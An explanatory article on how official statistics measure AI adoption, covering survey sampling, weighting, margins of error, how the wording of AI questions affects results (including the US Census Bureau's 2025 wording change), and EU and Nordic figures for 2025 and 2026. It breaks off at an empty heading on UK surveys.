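# Measuring the Spread of Artificial Intelligence with Official Statistics

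## What official statistics are, and why surveys are used to count AI users

Official statistics are the figures that public bodies produce about a country's people, economy and environment, under published methods and legal guarantees of independence and confidentiality. Examples include the unemployment rate, the inflation rate and the census count. Most governments give main responsibility for them to one agency, the national statistical office (NSO), such as Statistics Canada, Statistics Sweden or the UK's Office for National Statistics. In recent years some of these offices have begun to ask samples of the public whether they use artificial intelligence, and what for. An expert group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, compared such questions from Austria, Brazil, Colombia, South Korea, Slovenia and the United Kingdom in its *Report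 of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence through household surveys* (2025).

A national statistical office (NSO) is usually the only government body whose main job is statistics. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Handbook on Management and Organization of National Statistical Systems* (2025) advises governments to keep this arrangement and to give the office no administrative or political tasks. People would have a reason to distort their answers if the office also paid benefits or inspected workplaces. Ministries often produce official statistics too, normally under the same statistical law as the NSO. In South Korea, for example, the Ministry of Science and ICT runs the survey of internet use.

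### The Fundamental Principles

The common rules for official statistics are the ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics. European statisticians adopted them in 1991 and the UN Statistical Commission did so in 1994, according to the United Nations Statistics Division's page *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. The UN General Assembly then endorsed them on 29 January 2014 in its resolution *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014).

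Several of the ten principles bear on counting AI users. Principle 2 has statisticians choose their methods on professional grounds alone, which matters when a government would like a high number to show that its AI strategy works. Principle 3 requires them to publish their sources and methods, and Principle 4 entitles them to object in public when somebody misuses a figure. Principle 6 makes individual answers "strictly confidential" and restricts them to statistical purposes, so an employee who uses a chatbot against company rules can safely admit it to an interviewer. Principle 5 lets offices draw on any source, including administrative records, as long as they weigh quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents. Official statistics therefore usually come from random samples, but their definition doesn't require it.

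No court enforces a General Assembly resolution, so the principles get their force from national law. The United Nations Statistics Division reports that many countries have modelled their statistical legislation on the principles since the early 1990s.

Offices also try to ask the same question in the same way each year, so that a change in the figure reflects a real change. They do not always manage this with AI. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in the production of goods and services" and began to ask about use "in any business function". Goldschlag points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, that the reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10 to 17 percent. Readers can see where the series breaks because the Bureau publishes its wording.

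### How interviews become a national percentage

A statistical office cannot interview everybody, so it interviews a random sample. Statisticians begin with a sampling frame, a list that covers the population as nearly as possible. It may be a population register, a list of addresses, or a map of small areas whose dwellings fieldworkers then list on foot. Statisticians draw names or addresses from the frame at random. The result is a probability sample if everyone on the list has some chance of selection and the office can calculate that chance, though the chances need not be equal. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Handbook of Surveys on Individuals and Households* (2025) centers on such samples. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the revised handbook in March 2026, according to *Data Collection* (2026), a notice from the International Association of Survey Statisticians (IASS).

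In a hypothetical country, a register lists a million adults, 600,000 in cities and 400,000 in the countryside. The statistics office wants a reliable figure for the countryside as well as for the nation, so it draws 1,000 people from the cities and 1,000 from the countryside and asks whether they have used an AI chatbot in the last three months.

| | Cities | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 600,000 | 400,000 |
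| People drawn | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who answered | 500 | 800 |
| Adults each answer stands for | 1,200 | 500 |
| People who answered yes | 200 | 160 |
| Estimated users | 240,000 | 80,000 |

Each city adult had a 1 in 600 chance of selection, so each person drawn there represents 600 adults. Each person drawn in the countryside represents 400. These numbers are called design weights. But only half of the city sample and four fifths of the rural sample answered. The simplest correction is to have the people who answered also represent those in the same area who did not, which raises the weights to 1,200 and 500. The estimate is then 320,000 users in a million adults, or 32 percent. Ignoring the weights and dividing the 360 people who said yes by the 1,300 interviewed would give 28 percent, because most of the interviews took place in the countryside, where a smaller share of people use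 chatbots. In practice, statistical offices usually also calibrate the weights, adjusting them until the sample matches known population counts by age, sex or region.

The margin of error describes how far the 32 percent might be from the true share because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* answers yes, the margin at the usual 95 percent level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.32 and *n* = 1,300, the margin is 2.5 percentage points. But the invented sample was not a simple random one, since a city answer counts for more than twice as much as a rural answer. Calculating the uncertainty separately for the two groups and then combining the results gives 2.8 points. The design effect is the square of the larger margin divided by the square of the smaller, or about 1.2. It means that the 1,300 interviews give as much information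 as roughly 1,060 from a simple random sample. The office would report 32 percent, plus or minus 2.8 points. If it repeated the survey many times, about 95 in every 100 ranges calculated this way would contain the true share.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a simple random sample of 1,000 people. Doubling the sample to 2,000 reduces the margin by only about one point. A subgroup of 200 within the sample has a margin of 6.9 points, which many readers of AI statistics overlook when they want to know about groups such as nurses or programmers under 25. If 15 percent of 200 sampled nurses use AI one year and 20 percent of another 200 do the next, chance alone could account for the rise.

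The margin of error covers only the chance involved in drawing the sample. In the invented country, the city estimate also assumes that the 500 people who never answered resemble the 500 who did. Suppose 60 percent of the missing people used chatbots. The true share would then be 50 percent in the cities and 38 percent nationally. The published "32 percent, plus or minus 2.8" would be six points too low, and nothing in the answers would reveal the error. Calibration helps if the missing people differ in something the office has counts for, such as age, but it does little if they differ in their taste for new technology, which no register records. Nonresponse causes bias only when the people who stay away differ in the thing measured. A low response rate therefore does not by itself prove a figure wrong, but it does leave more room for bias.

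The margin of error doesn't cover other kinds of error either. A telephone survey misses people without telephones. Household surveys normally leave out homeless people and residents of prisons, barracks and nursing homes. Respondents may also misunderstand the question. AAPOR concludes that nobody can calculate a margin for all the errors in a poll taken together. This is also true of official surveys.

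### Whom the surveys ask

Three kinds of household survey can carry questions on AI. Information and communication technology (ICT) surveys cover how people use the internet and digital devices, so a question on chatbots fits in easily. Labour force surveys, which produce the unemployment rate, record each person's occupation, hours and often pay, so a question on AI shows who uses it at work. In time-use surveys, people keep a diary of how they spent a day or two, which can show whether an activity happened and how long it lasted.

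Business surveys collect answers from firms, so their percentages don't measure the share of workers who use AI. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that in the US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, only 3.2 percent of firms used AI in production in 2016–2018, but those firms employed 12.6 percent of workers. The second figure includes everyone who worked at those firms, even people who never used the software. Finding the share of workers who use AI requires surveying workers.

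Employers are also badly placed to see some of what matters. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) notes that they know little about freelancers and the self-employed, or about what people do with AI at home. They may blame AI for layoffs to look innovative, known as "AI-washing", or play down its part to avoid upsetting staff. They also see only their own part of the economy. US employers reporting mass layoffs to the Bureau of Labor Statistics from 2004 to 2011 attributed about 11,000 layoffs a year to moving work abroad. Economists who later compared industries linked Chinese imports to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is a reason to be wary of asking either managers or workers for the cause of a change that reaches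 them through customers and competitors.

### Use, reliance and harm

A household survey could try to measure three different things about AI, and they need different questions.

The simplest measure is use, meaning whether a person used AI within a stated period. In practice, this covers only use the person knew about, since people cannot report using an AI system hidden inside a search engine or a bank's software.

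Reliance is how far a person's work, decisions or wellbeing depend on AI. Some members of the ITU group suggested using frequency of use as a proxy, with answers such as "rare", "frequent" and "near-constant". Frequency is easy to ask about but is only a rough measure of reliance. A translator may run every page through an AI system and still be able to work without it. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question about a drug dose and follows the answer has relied on it heavily.

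Harm means that AI has left a person worse off, for example because they lost money to a phone scam that used a cloned voice, or acted on a wrong answer. The victim may not be an AI user, so the denominator (the group of which a percentage is taken) has to be the whole population. A questionnaire that lets non-users skip the rest of the AI questions will miss many of the cases. Harm is also probably much rarer than use, so measuring it requires a larger sample. If 1 percent of the 1,300 people in the invented survey reported a harm, the national estimate would be based on 13 people.

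Official work on measuring AI has progressed furthest on use. The ITU group recommended that countries start by measuring use, awareness, frequency of use, the area of life in which people use AI, and the specific activities they use it for, a list that does not include harm. Several of the questionnaires the group compared include opinion questions, such as how worried people are that AI will replace their job, but these don't measure whether people have been harmed.

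### What company logs and opinion polls can do

AI companies already keep usage logs, which are records of what their customers do. These logs are available immediately, are very large, and show what people asked for without relying on anyone's memory. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic found from its own logs that software development and writing made up about half of the use of its models, and that 36 percent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. Goldschlag, who reviews this work, thinks that kind of detail would be hard to get from surveys.

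Company logs cannot yield a national percentage because each firm's logs cover only its own customers. Adding up several firms' logs would count someone who uses two chatbots twice and miss people who use none. A company has no random sample of people without accounts, so it cannot learn why they don't use its product. Surveys in Austria, Brazil, Colombia and Slovenia have asked non-users for their reasons. A firm may also stop publishing its figures when it no longer benefits from doing so.

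Opinion polls also reach people who don't use AI. Polling firms can write a question and report the result within weeks, and the established ones have long experience of doing it well. Still, Goldschlag finds them less open about their methods than statistical agencies, with smaller samples, and regards them as a complement to official figures. How a pollster recruits respondents matters more than which firm it is. The margin of error applies to a poll with a random sample, as it does to an official survey, but not to an opt-in web panel, because its members volunteered and nobody knows what chance each person had of joining. This weakness is worse for AI than for most topics, since people who sign up to answer questions online are likely to be comfortable with other online tools too.

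Estimates of AI use vary widely by source. For 2024, Goldschlag collects estimates of the share of US workers using AI at work that range from 12 percent (Gallup) to 30 percent (a survey by academics). Pew Research Center found 16 percent, and another survey by academics found that 27 percent had used generative AI, which produces text or images on request, at work in the past week. Estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent. The top figure comes from a survey that asked senior executives about any AI-related technology, including robots and self-driving vehicles. Much of the variation comes from differing definitions, so it helps to check each survey's question and denominator before deciding that a figure is wrong.

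The main weakness of official statistics is that they are slow. The AI questions in the 2023 Annual Business Survey covered 2020 to 2022, and the results came out in autumn 2024. They described a period almost entirely before ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Statistical offices can publish faster, as the Census Bureau does with its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which comes out every two weeks, less than a month after collection. But only 10 to 15 percent of the firms contacted for that survey reply, and the Bureau has to withhold about 28 percent of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality.

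Official statistics and private data work best together. Statistical agencies can tie their figures to a count of the whole population, which the National Academies note private data usually lack. Private data arrive sooner and in finer detail, and are sometimes more representative. Researchers who checked both against near-complete tax records found that data from the payroll company ADP reflected small firms better than the government's monthly survey of employers.

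To count AI users, a statistical office has to define AI and write a question about it that people understand. It then needs a survey that can include the question, usually an existing ICT or labour force survey, and a way to check the answers against what people actually do. The next steps are to ask about reliance and harm, and to work out how to run these surveys where the statistical system is short of money or staff. The data are worth linking to employment and pay records, or using in forecasts, only after this work is done.

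## Defining AI use and wording the question

Before a statistical office asks people whether they use AI, it has to decide what counts as AI and what counts as using it. It also has to choose a reference period (the time the question covers) and a denominator (the group the percentage is based on). These choices can change the percentage by more than a year or two of real growth in AI use would.

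The closest thing to an international guide is the August 2025 report of the ITU subgroup. In September 2024, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showed its first questions on AI to the ITU's expert group on household surveys, and other countries wanted to know what they could ask. According to the ITU's *Terms of Reference 2025* (2025), the subgroup's job was to work out which kinds of AI use a household survey can reliably measure.

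### What counts as AI

The subgroup considered the OECD's definition, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Members preferred a simpler definition that Statistics Austria had adapted from the European Parliament. It describes AI as "technologies that imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity", and as systems that perceive their surroundings and solve problems to reach a goal.

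This definition is still very broad. It arguably covers a navigation app that reroutes a driver around a traffic jam, yet few drivers would tell an interviewer that they had used AI. The subgroup therefore intended the definition for the people who write questionnaires and train interviewers, and advised them to keep such language out of the questions.

An office can instead define AI by listing technologies. Ek and Montagnier (2021), in *AI Measurement in ICT Usage Surveys*, reviewed the official business surveys of seven countries and found several definitions. Eurostat's definition for firms named text mining, computer vision, speech recognition and machine learning, among others. An IT manager can work with such a list but may struggle when its entries overlap. The *Proposed Supplement Questions* that the US Census Bureau drafted for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) offered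 firms 18 technologies to tick, including machine learning, neural networks, deep learning and large language models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks built by deep learning, which is a kind of machine learning. A firm that used only ChatGPT could therefore correctly tick one of those boxes or all four.

Eurostat narrowed its questions for the general public to generative AI. People mostly know when they have used it, and it has been the fastest-moving part of the field since 2022. The resulting figure leaves out face recognition, recommendation systems and much else that a government may want to regulate, so it does not measure the share of people who use "AI" as a whole. A question about all AI covers more, but the answers depend on what each respondent thinks AI is. Goldschlag adds that this understanding shifts as the technology spreads,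 so the answers can change even if people's use of AI does not.

### Conscious use

People cannot report AI that they don't notice, so the ITU subgroup concluded that household surveys should ask only about conscious use, where people know they are using AI. Members accepted that this misses a great deal of use, but judged that it still shows how many people have adopted AI and which groups are falling behind, which is what policymakers most need from a survey.

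It is not always clear who counts as a conscious user. The subgroup's report counted people who notice that a platform they already use has added AI. The subgroup's lead used a stricter definition in the slides for its final presentation, the ITU's *Measuring AI through Household Surveys* (2025), describing conscious users as people who know they are using AI "and have decided to do so". Someone who runs a web search and reads the AI-written summary above the results meets the first definition but probably not the second. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) took a similarly strict approach in 2023, when it asked how far people had "chosen to use" AI in daily life. Either definition is defensible, but the interviewers' instructions have to state which one applies.

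### Examples, reference period and denominator

Subgroup members reported that "Have you used AI?" works badly on its own because respondents don't know what qualifies. Naming products helps, but it also changes who says yes. Brazil's survey names the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp, which reminds people who have used it but never opened a separate chatbot that they have used AI. Austria's survey names DeepL, a translation service.

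Product names in survey questions go out of date. The Austrian module that the subgroup listed for 2025 still named Google Bard, although Google had renamed it Gemini in February 2024. Slow procedures make this hard to avoid. According to Attwenger (2024), *Measuring how people use AI*, statisticians began assessing data needs for Eurostat's 2023 household survey in 2021, a working group approved the questionnaire in February 2022, and the legal acts were out by November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. One remedy is to start the question with a stable description ("tools that generate text or images") and follow it with product examples that can be replaced under a published rule. The subgroup also suggested an open-ended question in early rounds, where people can describe uses the questionnaire missed.

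Reference periods range from a month to a lifetime. A long period includes occasional users, but people forget or misdate what they did ten months ago. "Have you ever used" is the easiest question to answer but the least useful after a few years, because someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up still counts as a user. A one-month period gives a better picture of habits, though results can vary by season if many users are students. Three months is the common compromise, and ICT surveys usually measure internet use over the same period.

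The choice of denominator affects the measured rate of AI use most where many people are offline. Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026) reports that about a third of people in the EU had used generative AI in 2025 and 94 percent had used the internet in the previous three months. Dividing by internet users instead of everybody raises the rate only from about 33 to 35 percent. In a country where 50 percent of adults are online and 20 percent use AI, the same switch would double the rate to 40 percent. The age range surveyed also affects the rate. The EU regulation for the 2026 survey, published on EUR-Lex, requires countries to cover people aged 16 to 74 and lets them choose whether to include older people. If older people use AI less, a survey of all adults will show a lower rate than Eurostat's for the same country.

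The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 percent of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the figure to 32 percent, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. As with the Annual Business Survey, the weighted figure counts all employees at firms that use AI, including those who never use it themselves.

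### Activities, purposes and the five indicators

A ministry learns little from a single yes-or-no answer, so most statistical offices also ask what people use AI for. They can break use down by activity, such as translating a text or generating an image, or by domain (area of life), such as education, work or health care.

The ITU subgroup debated whether to break down AI use by activity or by domain. Activities are concrete and easy for people to recognize, but new ones keep appearing, and each change to the list makes it harder to compare years and countries. Domains are stable and match the way governments divide up policy. An education ministry, for example, wants a figure for education. Yet respondents may not connect a tool with a domain unless the question gives an example, such as using AI to look for a job. The subgroup did not choose between the two and asked for more testing first.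 It did recommend making the breakdown as full as possible and using it to help calculate the overall rate. A full list can also help people remember what they have done, since a person who says no to "AI tools" may say yes when an interviewer reads out "translate a text". However, adding items to the list can raise the overall rate even when behavior has not changed.

Members chose five priority indicators (use, awareness, frequency, domain and activity) through a short internal questionnaire. Use had the strongest support, followed by awareness. Members included awareness because it helps to interpret a "no" to a question on use, which could come from someone who has never heard of AI or from someone who knows it well and avoids it. Some members worried that awareness and conscious use overlap, and the subgroup asked for careful wording to distinguish them.

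It left several topics for later, including people's skill in using AI, their trust in it and their reasons for not using it, because it judged them either of limited interest so far or not yet clearly defined. Skill, for example, is hard to define because what a competent user has to know keeps changing with the tools.

The full expert group accepted the recommendations in September 2025. According to the ITU's meeting summary (2025), members were uneasy about adding questions to ICT questionnaires that were already long. They renewed the subgroup for 2026 and asked it to keep collecting national experiences, propose sets of questions for further study, and assess whether AI could enter the core set of ICT household indicators. The subgroup completed its report, the ITU's *EGH subgroup on measuring the use of AI through household surveys* (2026), in August 2026, and its lead submitted it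 to the expert group's September meeting. The ITU's *EGTI/EGH Meetings Programme* (2026) includes an hour on AI and another session on updating the manual on household ICT surveys. Offices drafting questions now should consult both the 2025 and 2026 reports.

### Five questions put to one population

The subgroup's comparison of existing surveys shows the effects of these choices. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran its own international survey.

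| Survey | What counts as a yes | Products named | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | Used generative AI tools to create content such as text, images, code or video | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, LLaMA, Midjourney, DALL-E | Last 3 months |
| Brazil, 2025 | Used AI tools | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI in WhatsApp | Last 3 months |
| Canada, 2022 | Noticed AI in any of a list of applications | None | Any time |
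| UK, 2023 | Used AI chatbots | None | Past month |
| UNDP, 2025 | Used AI tools at any frequency | ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot | Past 12 months |

Canada's question is about awareness, not use, but a headline writer could easily report it as use. Suppose the same 100 invented adults answer every question honestly. Each cell gives the number who say yes.

| Invented group | People | Eurostat | Brazil | Canada | UK | UNDP |
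|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write with a chatbot every week | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Ask a chatbot for facts every week | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tried a chatbot once, eight months ago | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Made a picture with an image generator two months ago | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Use Meta AI in WhatsApp, but think of it only if the question names it | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
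| Use no AI tools, but have noticed AI picking films for them | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| None of these | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 31 | 49 | 76 | 35 | 49 |

The rate ranges from 31 to 76 percent depending on the wording, even though nobody's behavior changes. The Canadian column is based on the assumption that everyone who has used an AI tool has also noticed AI in one of the listed applications. The Brazilian and UNDP wordings both give 49 percent, but they count partly different people. Brazil's includes the WhatsApp users, while UNDP's includes the people who tried a chatbot once. Two surveys that report the same rate may therefore be measuring different things.

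Eurostat's 31 percent depends on a guess about how the second group would answer. Someone who asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg gets text back, but people may disagree about whether that counts as using a tool "to create content". If all ten people in the group thought it did, the rate would be 41 percent.

### Cognitive testing

Statisticians find such problems through cognitive testing. An interviewer asks a small number of people to answer a draft question and then explain how they arrived at their answers. Typical follow-ups are "What did you think we meant by AI tools?" and "Can you put the question in your own words?" The participants need to vary in age, education and experience with computers, but they don't have to be a random sample, because the aim is to find misunderstandings, not to count them. The team then rewrites the question and tests it again.

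The ITU subgroup wants such tests to establish how people understand "AI" in the question, whether they recognize their own experience in the categories, whether the answer options seem complete, and how all this differs between groups. The tests should also cover each way of collecting answers. Luxembourg's version of the EU survey, STATEC's *ICT 2025* (2025), runs both by telephone and online, and online respondents have no interviewer to ask what a word means.

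In May 2025, the U.S. Office of Management and Budget, which must authorize federal surveys, approved an extension of the BTOS that included its planned AI supplement. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Non-Substantive Change Request*, the Bureau could submit the final AI questions only after it had finished cognitive testing.

### How one phrase changed the US figure

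Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's BTOS asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services". According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), this wording was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. The Economic Innovation Group lists other uses it missed, such as producing marketing material, organizing tax records and brainstorming ideas for new products. Under this wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. In November, when the survey asked about "any business function", the share was 17.3 percent.

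The new wording accounts for most of the 7.3-point jump, but AI use was also growing. The old series had gained 5.4 points in about 20 months, or a little over a quarter of a point a month. Two more months at that pace would add about half a point, which leaves nearly 7 points for the new phrase, more than the series had gained in those 20 months.

Economists had been puzzled that the US figure was so low. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* used European surveys to estimate how AI use in production relates to use for any purpose, then applied that relationship to the United States. By this estimate, the US was about level with the Netherlands, one of the heaviest users in Europe. The estimate depends on American firms dividing their AI use between production and other work much as European firms do, but the jump in November is consistent with it.

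The BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that forecasts from early 2025, at about 9 percent, matched actual use by the end of June. The change in wording prevents the same check on forecasts from the summer of 2025, because firms gave them under the narrow wording and the Bureau was measuring use under the broad one six months later.

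### Handling a break in a series

Changing the wording of a survey question can create what statisticians call a break in the series. The new wording may well be better, and keeping a bad question forever for the sake of comparison is no solution, but switching abruptly makes earlier and later results hard to compare.

The standard remedy is to overlap the two wordings for at least one round, giving each to a random half of the sample. Apart from chance, any difference between the halves is then due to the wording. The BTOS is large enough for this, since its panels contain about 200,000 firms and a 10 percent response rate would give 10,000 answers in each half. If the halves are treated as simple random samples, the margin of error on a difference between rates of 10 and 17 percent would be about one percentage point. For a household survey with 1,000 people in each half and rates near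 30 percent, the margin would be about four points, so the office may need to run the overlap for several rounds and combine the results.

Asking each person both versions of the question is cheaper and shows exactly who says yes to one and no to the other. But the first answer affects the second, because people who have just said no may try to be consistent.

The office should then publish both figures for the overlap and leave a visible gap in the chart. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1484* (2023) requires EU countries to describe in an annual quality report any change in definitions or questionnaire design that affects comparability over time or between countries.

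Rescaling the old figures to fit the new wording is usually unsafe. Multiplying the BTOS figure for early 2024 by 1.73, the ratio of 17.3 to 10, gives 8 percent, while adding the 7.3-point difference gives almost 12 percent. The later data cannot show which is right, because nobody asked firms in early 2024 whether they used AI only for emails and accounts.

### AI inside other software, and agents

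Offices will probably need to change their wording again soon. The ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a set of slides on the EU's surveys, lists as one challenge that so many products now contain AI, or are sold as if they did, that it's unclear what should count. An office can partly address this by asking separately about standalone tools, such as chatbots, and AI features inside programs people already had, such as a word processor or a messaging app. Publishing the two rates separately keeps the first one comparable with earlier years. For AI that people don't notice, the office can ask about the task ("Did you use automatic translation?") and decide which tasks involve AI. The answers then no longer depend on what the respondent knows about AI, but the office has to keep its classification up to date, and the result no longer measures conscious use.

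Agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps with little supervision, raise a different difficulty because the word "agent" is ambiguous. The Census Bureau's draft list put "virtual agents or chat bots" in a single box, and to many people "agent" means a real estate agent. Describing what the tool did is safer: "In the last three months, did an AI tool do something for you by itself, such as send a message, buy something or change files on your computer?" A statistical office would still have to test this wording, since some people may think of a standing order at their bank.

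Frequency of use is even harder to measure. Someone who set up an agent in January to sort incoming email could be counted as having used AI once or every day since. A question on how often people use AI rests on the assumption that they open it each time. Cognitive interviews with people who have such tools running would be a sensible first step toward a replacement.

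## Adding AI questions to household surveys of internet and technology use

Eurostat added its questions on generative AI to the EU's annual ICT survey of households. The survey has run since 2002, according to the methodological notes in Eurostat (2024), and first included questions on AI in 2025.

### How the EU survey works

Each year Eurostat updates a model questionnaire, and the statistical offices of the member states translate it, draw their own samples and collect the answers. Part of the questionnaire stays the same, while other blocks are included only in some years. Offices may hire a contractor for the fieldwork, as Luxembourg's STATEC did in 2025 with the research institute infas.

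Member states have to take part under a 2019 EU regulation, and the Commission adds two acts for every round. For 2025, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2515* (European Commission, 2024) listed 120 variables on the information society that countries had to collect and 26 optional ones. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2182* (European Commission, 2024) set the data formats and the content of the quality reports.

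This process produces a figure for every member state, but it is slow to add new topics. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1700* (2026), which lists the variables for the 2027 survey, reached the Council of the EU on 3 July 2026. If a new kind of AI tool became popular in August 2026, the EU survey could not include a variable for it until 2028. Countries can add questions sooner on their own. Norway and Sweden both had figures on generative AI for 2024, a year before the EU did.

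Most countries do the fieldwork in the second quarter and ask about the previous three months. In 2025 about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 answered in person, by telephone or online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026).

*IKT i husholdningene 2025* (Holmøy, 2026) describes Norway's 2025 survey round in detail. Norway is not in the EU but has to supply the data under the European Economic Area agreement. Statistics Norway drew 6,500 people aged 16 to 89 from the population register and sent them a link, followed by up to four reminders. Between 22 April and 25 May 2025, 2,262 of them completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 34.8 percent. Completing it online took 18 minutes on average. To save time, the office took data on income and education from government registers.

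This questionnaire has three questions on AI. The first is whether the person has used any generative AI tools in the last three months. Users then say whether this was for private purposes, for work or for formal education, and non-users give their main reason for not using them. In slides on designing these questions, Attwenger called AI a "hot topic" but "only one of many needs" that the survey had to cover.

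Two features of the Norwegian round probably raise the AI figure. First, graduates made up 37 percent of the people sampled but 48 percent of those who answered. If Norwegians at each level of education used AI at the average EU rate for that level, the unweighted answers would show about 37 percent using AI, compared with 34 percent for the full sample. Weighting by education removes most of that error. The second feature is harder to correct. Nearly everyone answered online and only 28 people by telephone, so people who never go online had little chance of being counted.

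The wording differs too. Our World in Data describes Eurostat's indicator as the use of tools "to create content". The Norwegian question has no such phrase, so it is more likely to count people who only ask a chatbot for facts. Norway had the highest rate in Europe in 2025, and the difference in wording may explain some of its lead.

### The first EU figures

In 2025, 32.7 percent of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to Eurostat figures released on 16 December and reported in The Sofia Globe's news item *Eurostat*. People could name several purposes: 25.1 percent had used it for personal purposes, 15.1 percent for work and 9.4 percent for formal education. The lowest national rates were 17.8 percent in Romania, 19.9 percent in Italy and 22.5 percent in Bulgaria, and the highest was 48.4 percent in Denmark.

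Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) breaks the figure down by group, and data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* adds the rate for people aged 25 to 64.

| Group, EU, 2025 | Used generative AI in the last 3 months |
|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 64% |
| Aged 25–64 | 33% |
| Aged 65–74 | 7% |
| High level of education | 49% |
| Medium level of education | 26% |
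| Little or no formal education | 22% |
| Men | 35% |
| Women | 30% |

Age makes the biggest difference. The rate for people with little education would probably be even lower if that group excluded teenagers still at school.

Some percentages in Eurostat's article are also easy to misquote. It puts the share of people using generative AI for work at over 50 percent in every age group from 25 to 64, but only 33 percent of people aged 25 to 64 used generative AI for any purpose, so the work figures must be shares of AI users. The same is true of the 62 percent of 16-to-24-year-olds who used it for education. Since 64 percent of that age group used generative AI, 62 percent of those users is about 40 percent of all young people, which matches the figure data.europa.eu gives.

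### One year later

Three countries had published results from the 2026 round by the end of November. Statistics Finland (Tilastokeskus) reports its figures in *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026), and the Latvian statistical office (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde) reports its figures in *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026). The Norwegian figures appear in a magazine report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI brukes i nesten alle hjem og i fem av ti bedrifter*.

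| Country | Denominator | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | People aged 16–89 | 41% | 58% | 17 |
| Norway | People aged 16–79 | 54% | 69% | 15 |
| Latvia | Internet users | 35.1% | 58.2% | 23.1 |

The 2026 figures for AI use in Finland (58 percent) and Latvia (58.2 percent) are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. Statistics Finland includes people up to age 89, while the Latvian figure covers only internet users. Eurostat, which stops at 74, put Finland at 46 percent in 2025, five points above the national figure. Only 4 percent of Finns aged 75 to 89 used AI that year, so they account for the whole gap if they are about one in eight of those surveyed. The same adjustment raises Finland's 2026 figure to roughly 64 percent of people aged 16 to 74. In Latvia, 94.3 percent of residents use the internet regularly, so 58.2 percent of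 internet users is about 55 percent of residents. After these adjustments, Finland is about nine points ahead. Statistics Sweden's *Generative AI tools are becoming part of everyday life in Sweden* (2025) uses yet another denominator, reporting 37 percent of everyone aged 16 or older.

Much of the growth came from private use. In Latvia, private use rose from 28 to 53 percent of internet users, while use for work rose from 15.5 to 24.8 percent. In Finland, the share of the population using AI in their free time nearly doubled, to 42 percent, while fewer than one in three used it for work. A survey of employers would have missed most of this private use.

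The increase also reached older people. Among Latvian internet users aged 55 to 64, the rate tripled from 12.1 to 36.8 percent. Among those aged 16 to 24 it rose from 72.7 to 91.3 percent, which leaves little room for further growth. In Norway the largest rise, 23 points, was among people aged 75 to 79, but only about 114 people of that age answered in 2025. With a similar number in 2026, the margin of error on the change would be around 12 points. The rise is real, but use could easily have grown faster in another age group.

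As of 5 December 2026, there were no EU-wide results for the 2026 round, so the latest EU figure was 32.7 percent, for the first months of 2025. Eurostat planned to update its main article on the survey in December 2026 and its more detailed article on AI in April 2027.

The survey's figure for AI use over three months is certainly too low by now. The European Commission's Special Eurobarometer, an opinion survey from February and March 2026, found that around 40 percent of citizens used generative AI at least weekly, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. The two surveys have different samples, but fewer people should use AI weekly than use it at any time in three months.

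Norway gives an idea of how quickly such a figure goes out of date. Its rate was 36 percent in 2024, according to *Norwegian companies accelerate* (Bogumił 2025), and has since risen by 18 and then 15 points. At 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, a figure from May is about 9 points too low when Eurostat publishes it in mid-December and about 24 points too low a year later, just before the next figure replaces it. Not every country's rate is rising this fast, but anyone quoting an annual figure on AI should give the date of the interviews, which may be long before the date of publication.

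### Two faster surveys in the UK

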